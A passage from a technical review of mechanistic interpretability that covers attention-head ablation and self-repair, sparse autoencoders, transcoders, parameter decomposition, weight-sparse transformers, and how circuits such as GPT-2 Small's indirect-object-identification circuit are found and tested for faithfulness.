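$$A_{tj}\,x_j\,W_VW_O$$

where $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$. A large weight $A_{tj}$ has little effect if the rest of this product is small, or if it points in a direction that no later part uses. An attention pattern is thus a source of hypotheses about a head, which researchers then have to test by intervention. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the turn from displaying attention to ablating heads as a response to this dispute.

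### Functions that move between heads

Ablation is also difficult because functions do not stay in one place. When Voita and colleagues pruned their encoder, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well, and some heads ended up with several functions. Conversely, several heads can share one role. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) found that four heads in a small two-layer model filled two roles, with two heads in each. A single computation can also be spread over several heads, none of which carries it out alone.

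In Voita and colleagues' experiment, functions moved during further training. A language model can also compensate for a missing part within the same run, with no change to its weights, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a language model with seven billion parameters that was completing factual statements. They removed whole attention layers, not single heads. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer than it had before.

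They compared two measures of a part's importance. The direct effect is what the part's output adds to a logit through the unembedding, without passing through any later part. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the researcher ablates the part and lets all later parts respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a part should also deprive later parts of its output.

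A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose that a model's preference for the right answer is the sum of contributions from head A, a later head B and everything else:

| Intervention | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Remove A | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Remove B | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

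Head A supplies 2.0 of the 3.2 units, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.6, because B's contribution rises from 0.2 to 1.6. Removing B alone lowers the total by 0.2, so a researcher who ablates heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Removing both lowers it by 2.2, almost three times the sum of the separate reductions.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on general text. Their formula subtracts the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the logit:

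$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

For head A, this gives $-0.6-(-2.0)=1.4$. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several families of models. Self-repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still made the prediction somewhat worse. It also varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes exceeded the original effect and improved the prediction. No fixed correction, such as doubling every ablation score, would therefore recover a head's real contribution.

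Self-repair doesn't require a second head that performs the same function. Part of it comes from normalisation, the step that divides the final residual vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

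Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.02\times10-1.02\times0.5=-0.31$, a smaller drop than 0.5, even though no other head or MLP has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

Copy suppression is another cause of self-repair. McDougall and colleagues studied prompts such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which should continue with "Anna". In GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and head 10.7 and a similar head in layer 11 partly suppress it. Removing the name movers leaves less copying to suppress, so these two heads interfere less with the right answer. This effect accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair on the task. Other heads, known as backups, instead attend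 more to the names when the name movers are not copying them.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report figures for the same task that resemble the made-up example. Removing the three name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check whether this rise helped preserve the behaviour, they removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their usual outputs, and the preference fell by a further 0.57.

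They also proved a limit on what researchers can learn from an intact model. If head B contributed nothing until A was removed, its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it could all match those of a head with no role in the task. Researchers could not then distinguish the two heads with any score based on these measurements. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In the earlier made-up example, B's effect grows from 0.2 to 1.6.

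This method scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best standard score from the intact model was 0.665. The method needs a known set of heads to remove, and it is less precise outside this well-studied case. In twelve further tests on GPT-2 Small, its ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

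### When one head can stand in for another

Self-repair depends on how the model responds to an ablation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, published in September, asked whether one head could replace another if the researcher adjusted its strength. They call this conditional functional substitutability. For an input $x$, they remove head $i$, multiply the output of another head $j$ in the same layer by a number $\alpha$, and search for the value of $\alpha$ that brings the model closest to its original output:

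$$S_{i\to j}(x)=1-\frac{\min_{\alpha}D_{i\to j}(x;\alpha)}{D_i^{\text{drop}}(x)}$$

The denominator is the change in the output when head $i$ is removed, and the numerator is the change that remains after the best adjustment. If removing a head changes the output by 0.010 and strengthening another reduces this to 0.004, then $S$ is 0.6. The measure is asymmetric because $j$ may be able to replace $i$ even when $i$ cannot replace $j$.

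In tests on an image classifier built as a transformer, the best of five candidate replacement heads recovered 37 per cent of the damage on average. Familiar measures did not identify the best replacement. Whether one head could replace another had almost no correlation with the similarity of their weights, attention patterns or outputs, and a correlation of only 0.24 with the usual measure of a head's importance.

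The best substitute also changed from image to image. For a typical head, the most frequent choice was best on only 31 per cent of 32 images, hardly more than if the best substitute had been picked at random from five candidates. But the choice was not random noise, since it stayed the same in 83 per cent of cases after a slight change of colour, compared with 17 per cent between different images.

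The 37 per cent figure needs some caution because much of the recovery came from tuning the strength of the substitute heads. Heads chosen by simpler methods, including at random, recovered 20 to 26 per cent with the same tuning. Without tuning, the best substitute recovered 12 per cent. These comparisons also used only 12 images. A high score shows that another head's output could do much of the same work after an outside adjustment, which the model may never make itself.

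Chen and colleagues also found that, in the Qwen2.5 family of language models, the average score of the best substitute rose from 0.27 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.44 at 14 billion. The score also rose, from 0.16 to 0.27, when each head had only two candidates, so the greater choice of heads in larger models doesn't fully explain the increase. If this pattern is general, ablating heads one at a time will become less informative as models grow.

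### What "head X does Y" has to establish

The sentence "head X does Y" can express several claims, and they need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| X contributes directly to Y | X's output changes the relevant logits through the unembedding |
| The model depends on X for Y | Y gets worse when a researcher removes X and later parts are free to respond |
| X has no role in Y | Removing X makes no difference, even when possible backups are also removed or held at their usual outputs |
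| Y is X's main function | Keeping only the part of X that does Y preserves most of X's effect on a broad range of inputs |

To be mechanistic, a positive claim about a head must also explain what makes the head attend where it does and what it writes as a result. Self-repair weakens negative claims most, because a small ablation effect may only mean that something else compensated for the head. A large effect still shows that the behaviour depended on the head under the conditions of the test.

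Every version also needs a stated range of inputs. Michel and colleagues repeated their ablations on a different kind of text and found a correlation above 0.5 between heads' importance on the two datasets. This suggests that some heads matter across different kinds of text, but the correlation is too weak to assume that a particular head does.

Researchers had described head 10.7 in two other ways before anyone studied it on general text. On prompts about who gave what to whom, it was a "negative name mover" that lowered the logit of the right name. On repeated random tokens, it was an "anti-induction" head that lowered the logit of the next token in the pattern, which an induction head raises. Both descriptions were accurate for their prompts, but they made the head look as if it worked against the model. On web text, the same mechanism reduces the model's overall error, because the token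 it suppresses is often wrong.

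## Could parts learned from the model replace heads as the units?

Because one head may do several jobs and several heads may share a single job, researchers have looked for learned components that need not match any head, neuron or layer.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write an activation vector $h$ with $m$ dimensions as a weighted sum of $d$ feature directions:

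$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\,w_i,\qquad d>m$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, such as whether the text is in French, and $w_i$ is its direction. At most $m$ directions can be at right angles to one another, so some of the $d$ directions must overlap. If each direction has length one, reading the vector along $w_i$ gives

$$w_i\cdot h=f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}f_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It does little harm if features are sparse, meaning most are zero on any one input.

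Suppose a single number, $h=f_1-f_2$, stores two features that are never negative. When only one feature is present, the sign of $h$ shows which one it is. A readout that sets negative numbers to zero recovers $f_1$ from $h$ and $f_2$ from $-h$, with errors that become negligible as the features become rarer. No linear readout can explain more than half of the variance of either feature.

A neuron that stores two features like this is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because a network could also have one dimension per feature but use directions that don't line up with its neurons. In both cases, the neurons are the wrong units. A head has a similar problem, since its matrices act on the whole residual stream and can read and write many features at once.

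### Features from sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these feature directions. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a long list of numbers called latents, sets all but the $k$ largest to zero, and rebuilds $x$ from the rest:

$$a=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b'$$

Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then a candidate feature direction, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate its latent. Other versions replace the fixed number $k$ with a penalty.

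A sparse autoencoder describes what the model represents at one point but not how the model computes it. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent also contributes to the outputs of later MLP layers. Researchers use transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another on a prompt.

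The researcher chooses the number of latents, and this choice affects what the latents mean. In a larger dictionary, a latent that responded to punctuation in general might be replaced by separate latents for commas, brackets and full stops, which is called feature splitting. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured it in a small language model with transcoders of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. The number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, and 57 per cent of those in the smaller per-layer transcoder matched more than one in the larger. In the extreme case, a transcoder could give every training example its own latent, and it would then reproduce the model's behaviour without explaining it.

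### Directions inside one head

Singular value decomposition avoids the choice of dictionary size, because it splits a matrix into a number of parts that the matrix itself determines:

$$W=\sum_{k}\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{T}$$

Each term has an input direction, an output direction and a strength $\sigma_k$. All the input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are all the output directions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied this to the QK and OV products of every head in GPT-2 Small, and to its MLP matrices. They multiplied each term by a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to minimise

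$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p_{m}\big)+\lambda\sum_k m_k$$

where $p$ is the original model's prediction and $p_m$ is the masked model's. The second term pushes masks towards zero, so that only directions the task needs should survive. In the OV and MLP matrices, a suppressed direction carried its value from a corrupted prompt, which kept the input to later layers realistic.

The mask kept about 9 per cent of the directions on the task of completing "Tom gave a ball to" with the right name. The masked model answered correctly 70 per cent of the time, and the full model 79 per cent. The method did less well on a task about comparing numbers, where the masked model matched the full model exactly only 33 per cent of the time.

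Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, one of the three name movers in GPT-2 Small, and found several directions in it with different functions. The strongest responded to the first token of a text 20 to 25 times as much as to later tokens. Another separated names such as "Mary" from action words such as "gave", with average activations of 3.52 and −4.44. A third responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one prompt, its value was 5.22 for the first "Kevin" and 2.07 for the second. If these directions are real units, "name mover" is a label for the combined result of several computations.

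That condition is hard to establish. Singular value decomposition returns directions at right angles even if the model's functions overlap. It also returns no more directions than the rank of the matrix, which is 64 for the QK product of these heads, so it cannot separate more functions than that in superposition. Ahmad and colleagues reversed the model's choice between "he" and "she" by changing the strength of certain directions, but they acknowledge that their masks don't establish the causal role of each direction. Because they decomposed each head separately, they also could not find a computation that several heads share.

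### Writing the weights as a sum of simple parts

Parameter decomposition also splits weight matrices into simple parts, but it learns the parts from how the model uses its weights. The version by Bushnaq and colleagues, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each matrix as

$$W=\sum_{c}u_cv_c^{T}+\Delta$$

Each term $u_cv_c^{T}$ is a rank-one matrix, which the team call a subcomponent. It measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in the input and writes that amount in the direction $u_c$. The directions need not be at right angles, and a matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exactly equal to the original weights. The query matrices of all heads in a layer form one large matrix, as do the key matrices, so one subcomponent can extend across every head.

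Many different sums satisfy this equation. Even the 2-by-2 identity matrix can be written as a sum of two rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, one for each rotation of the axes. VPD selects among the possible sums by adding the condition that the model should need only a few subcomponents on any one input.

A separate network estimates a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token position. Zero means that one could remove the subcomponent there without changing the model's output. During training, the method replaces the weights with

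$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^{T}+m_{\Delta}\Delta,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1,\quad 0\le m_\Delta\le 1$$

and penalises any change in the model's predictions. It also penalises high importance values, a large remainder, and subcomponents that are important on many tokens. This last penalty discourages one subcomponent from combining unrelated jobs.

Most importantly, $m_c$ lets a subcomponent with zero importance be fully on, fully off or anywhere between, in any combination with the others. VPD draws some combinations at random and searches for others, called adversarial ablations, that do as much damage as possible. Suppose that subcomponent A adds 3 to a logit and subcomponent B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all supposedly unimportant parts together would accept an explanation that mentioned neither. Removing A alone lowers the logit by 3, so VPD has to count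 both as important.

The same requirement discourages feature splitting. If VPD replaced one general subcomponent with many narrow copies, each important for only one kind of input, some ablations would leave several copies on at once. Their combined output would be wrong, which would raise the penalty.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use. An average token position needed 205 of those in use, or 2.1 per cent.

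The sparse description performs considerably worse than the original model. Keeping only the causally important subcomponents raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold. The original model had reached losses in that range after about 8 to 12 per cent of its training.

### A previous-token computation across several heads

The model's second layer has a previous-token head, like the one in the induction circuit. This head puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, but other heads in the layer also attend to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues used the decomposition to see whether these heads share a computation.

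If we substitute the sums for the query and key matrices, the attention score of head $h$ from position $t$ to position $j$ becomes, apart from the remainders,

$$\mathrm{score}^{h}_{tj}=\sum_{c,c'}(x_t\cdot v_c)\,\big[(u^{h}_{c})^{T}R_{t-j}\,u^{h}_{c'}\big]\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_j)$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. The vector $u^h_c$ is the part of $u_c$ that belongs to head $h$, and $R_{t-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. The two outer factors are the same for every head, and only the factor in square brackets differs. A single pair of subcomponents can therefore direct attention in several heads.

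One pair fitted this description. The query subcomponent was important on 96.7 per cent of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8 per cent. Across several heads, the bracketed factor was largest at short distances. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other query subcomponents in the layer made no noticeable difference.

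The heads seem to jointly compute where to attend but move different information from there. Their OV parts mostly read from different directions in the residual stream, but this is weak evidence because random matrices would overlap about as little. The evidence for the shared attention computation is much stronger because it includes the ablation. An explanation of the previous-token head alone would have covered only part of that computation.

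### How the subcomponents compare with transcoders

With each method's usual training, VPD raised the model's loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the output of each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output as well, VPD no longer had a consistent advantage.

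The methods also did about equally well on intruder detection, which tests whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs. A language model is given several texts that activate the unit and one that does not, and must pick the odd one out. VPD's scores were competitive only after the team ignored importance values below 0.1.

VPD and the transcoders differed most clearly in feature splitting. When the team varied VPD's capacity from half to four times that of the main run, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the smallest version, 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in use had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 per cent for the transcoders.

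Subcomponents are also pieces of the weights, so researchers can edit them directly. The team found one in the third layer's MLP that was important at the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its write direction $u_c$ with one that raises the logit of "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as ":o". The edit worked and required no training.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small low-rank addition to the same matrix. With 947 examples, the trained addition had fewer side effects than the manual edit, near emoticons and elsewhere. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but more on other text. They had also picked a favourable case, a behaviour with a few subcomponents devoted to it. The edit is good evidence that this subcomponent does what its label describes, but not that manual editing works better than training.

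### Tying weights to activation features

VPD learns what a matrix inside the model does mainly from changes in the final output, which may come many layers later. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, published in September, train on the output of the matrix itself. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), approximates $y=Wx$ by

$$\hat{y}=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$$

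The gate $g_c$ is 1 when feature $c$ of a sparse autoencoder is active and 0 otherwise, so each weight component is paired with one activation feature. ASPD trains the autoencoder and the weight components together so that the features reconstruct the residual stream and the components reconstruct $y$. A transcoder is a special case in which the weight component reads the same direction that detects the feature.

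Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models, using intruder detection with a chance score of 0.20:

| Model | Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder as a decomposition | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | MLP input, layer 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MLP output, layer 13 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Attention output, layer 17 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

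VPD scored at or near chance on the two larger models. Giving it the same local training target helped only a little, raising its score on Qwen-3-8B to 0.24. The team also deleted the components most closely linked to a chosen feature and checked the result with a separately trained autoencoder. In Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's deletions were 6.7 times as selective as random ones, while VPD's were slightly less selective than random.

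These results show that ASPD works in much larger models, but they don't show that its components are more faithful to the computation. Intruder detection measures whether the inputs that activate a component have something in common. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects on their measures.

They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and examined head 5 of layer 5, which acts as an induction head. One of its query components was active on names, and one of its key components was active on tokens that follow names. Deleting the pair from the weights suppressed the induction attention pattern. They could not find a more specific component, such as one for tokens that follow "John".

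### Training models whose built-in parts are easier to read

The case against built-in units may be weaker than it looked. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder latents. Another option is to keep neurons and attention channels as the units and train the model to make them meaningful.

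In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this by forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually raising the proportion of zeros. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

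The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it with every other node fixed at its average value. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with the same prediction loss.

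One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The last position therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

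In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A post about the same work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a new model as a downside worth accepting, because doing so guarantees few connections between units.

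A readable sparse model also doesn't explain the dense models that people use. To connect the two, the team trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and passed the change through the bridges. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

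### Part of the model or by-product of the method?

Every method that learns units from a finished model will return units from any network, so finding them is not evidence that the model uses them. Being able to label a unit well is not evidence of this either. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

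A stronger test is to run the learned units under conditions that differ from their training. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model with transcoders trained to match the model's final output. When each transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training, the loss rose by as little as 0.18. When each received activations altered by the earlier replacements, transcoders trained in the same way raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. Accurate copies of the four layers would have done about equally well in both cases, so these transcoders had partly fitted their training conditions. With VPD, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 across both conditions, which is more stable but worse than the best transcoders under their training conditions.

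The case for parameter decomposition is that its subcomponents are made of the model's own weights and run through its architecture. They also have to survive ablation in any combination, which rules out many artificial solutions. But VPD only partly meets this requirement. A 20-step search for harmful ablations changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 160-step search changed them by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since a long enough search can exploit random noise in unused weights, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

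Asking for as few parts as possible also risks missing duplicates when a model has two mechanisms for the same job. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tested parameter decomposition on a toy model designed to have such redundancy, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicate attention parts. In a language model, a decomposition for code that uses two Python libraries seemed to capture everything relevant, but one for web-page styling code showed early signs of missing duplicates. A decomposition could therefore omit backup heads like those in GPT-2 Small.

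If the units belong to the model, repeated runs of a method should also find the same ones. Ordinary transcoders do this better than VPD. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the units from two runs, the average similarity was 0.81 for transcoders trained layer by layer, where 1 means identical directions. For VPD, it was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. The researchers value agreement between runs but give more weight to faithfulness, and they doubt that a model must have only one correct decomposition.

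Weight-sparse training avoids part of this problem because its units are the weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, make this argument and test whether single weights have describable roles. They removed one weight at a time, and a language model wrote a short rule for where the removal mattered, such as at the words "import" and "from". A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of all positions and if restoring the weight only at those positions recovered at least 75 per cent of the loss on new text.

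About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled in a model from Gao and colleagues passed reliably, as did 9.6 per cent in a second sparse model. The figures for two dense models were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. Most of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed, and a rule of this kind shows only where a weight matters, not what it computes there.

Gao and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence by using a circuit to predict errors on new inputs. In one sparse model, the circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal, so that the model closes a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

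Even if the units are real, which ones a circuit includes can be an artifact of the search. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task. The model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, which the original model had no reason to do. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. In another circuit, a node that was active on men's names in the full model was active on women's names after pruning.

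Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. A parameter decomposition researcher commenting on the post reported similar problems when pruning graphs of subcomponents. If a search can remove any set of nodes from a large network, it can find sets whose effects cancel to give the right answer. The researcher's remedy was to ablate random or adversarially chosen subsets of the discarded nodes, as VPD does in training.

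## What does a circuit explain, and how is it tested?

Whether the units are heads, neurons or learned features, a circuit is a claim about which of them work together on a task. To state such a claim, researchers draw the model as a graph $M$. Its nodes are the units, and its edges run from each unit to the later units that read its output. A circuit $C$ is a subgraph of $M$. To see what it does alone, researchers run the model on an input $x$ and overwrite every activation $a$ outside the circuit with a replacement value $\tilde a$:

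$$C(x)=M\big(x\mid do(a=\tilde a)\big),\qquad a\notin C$$

To pick out a particular subgraph with this formula, a researcher must also choose a set of prompts, a metric for comparing outputs and the replacement values used in ablation. A circuit is therefore always specific to a task and to these choices.

### How GPT-2 Small chooses between two names

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The experiments on name movers and their backups used prompts of this kind. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had found the circuit that contains those heads. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, and its logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

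A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 heads that they say carry it out, and sorted them into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
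| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | Find the same position through the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | "to" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

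The S-inhibition heads connect the two halves of the procedure. At the token "to", they attend mostly to the second "John", where the duplicate-token and induction heads have written information that this name occurred before. They pass this information into the queries of the name movers, which then attend to "Mary" instead of the first "John".

To find these connections, the team worked backwards from the logits using a method they call path patching. It changes a head's output only for chosen receivers, whereas ordinary activation patching changes it for every later part of the model. For example, to test whether a head directly affects the name movers' queries, they replaced its output with the one it gives on a sentence with three unrelated names, and held all other heads at their normal outputs. They recorded the resulting queries, inserted only these into a final run, and measured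 how far the logit difference fell.

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where it first stood. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by inserting outputs that these heads had produced on altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was approximately

$$2.31\,p+0.99\,w$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. The word signal $w$ is 1 if correct, 0 if it names an unrelated person and −1 if reversed. Reversing both should give −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the weight of the word signal, which the three-step procedure gives no reason to expect.

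Some of the mechanism remains unexplained. Wang and colleagues do not know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they left the MLP layers out of the analysis. Removing any single MLP layer except the first had little effect on performance, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when only the circuit $C$ runs normally, and let $M\setminus K$ be the model without a set of nodes $K$.

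| Test | Formula | Requirement | Result for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M)-F(C)\rvert$ | Small | 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87 per cent of 3.56 |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$ | Small for every $K\subseteq C$ | Small for random sets and whole classes, but up to 3.09 for the worst sets found |
| Minimality | $\lvert F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert$ | Large for every node $v$, for at least one $K$ without $v$ | At least 1 per cent of 3.56 for every node |

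Completeness is needed because a model may have duplicate mechanisms. Suppose two identical chains of heads, $C_1$ and $C_2$, can each do the task alone. A circuit containing only $C_1$ is then perfectly faithful, although it leaves out half of the mechanism. If we set $K=C_1$ and remove $K$ from both the circuit and the model, the empty circuit fails while the model still succeeds through $C_2$, and this large difference shows that the circuit is incomplete.

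The minimality test allows for duplicates too. Removing one head from $C_1$ makes no difference while $C_2$ still works, so the test first removes $C_2$ and then checks whether removing the head makes a difference.

The team compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, without backups or negative name movers. The simpler circuit missed the full model's score by only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it would have been the better explanation. It failed the completeness test on random sets and whole classes, while the 26-head circuit passed. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, both circuits did about equally badly. One set produced an error of 3.09 in the 26-head circuit, against an original logit difference of 3.56, which is strong evidence that the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

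### Automated circuit discovery

Finding the IOI circuit took a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the task, the prompts, the metric and how finely to divide the model. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

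1. It starts with the whole graph and visits the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, it takes one incoming edge at a time and replaces the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
3. It compares the change in the prediction with a threshold $\tau$. If $G$ is the full graph, $H$ the current subgraph and $H'$ the subgraph without the edge, it removes the edge for good when

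$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H')-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that other researchers had found by hand. One of these completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of the about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. All 68 belonged to the published circuit, and the algorithm recovered all five of that circuit's component types.

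The algorithm was worse at finding parts that work against the answer. On the IOI task, it missed the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference, because removing them improves that metric. When it optimised KL divergence, it found them only with a very small threshold. Results also varied with the metric and the corrupted prompts, and in one case with the order in which it tested the edges.

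Agreement with a published circuit doesn't prove that a search method works either, because hand-made circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones, as Conmy and colleagues point out. They therefore also ran the search on reset networks, which no longer had what they had learned in training. All methods reproduced the behaviour of trained networks better than that of reset ones, but two rival methods still had some success on the reset networks, which suggests that they can find circuits that do not exist. Pruning had the same problem in weight-sparse models, where it found a circuit for a nonsense task.

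### How the score depends on the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness score, say 87 per cent, depends on how the researcher ran the test as well as on the circuit itself. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in any such test, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to insert and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

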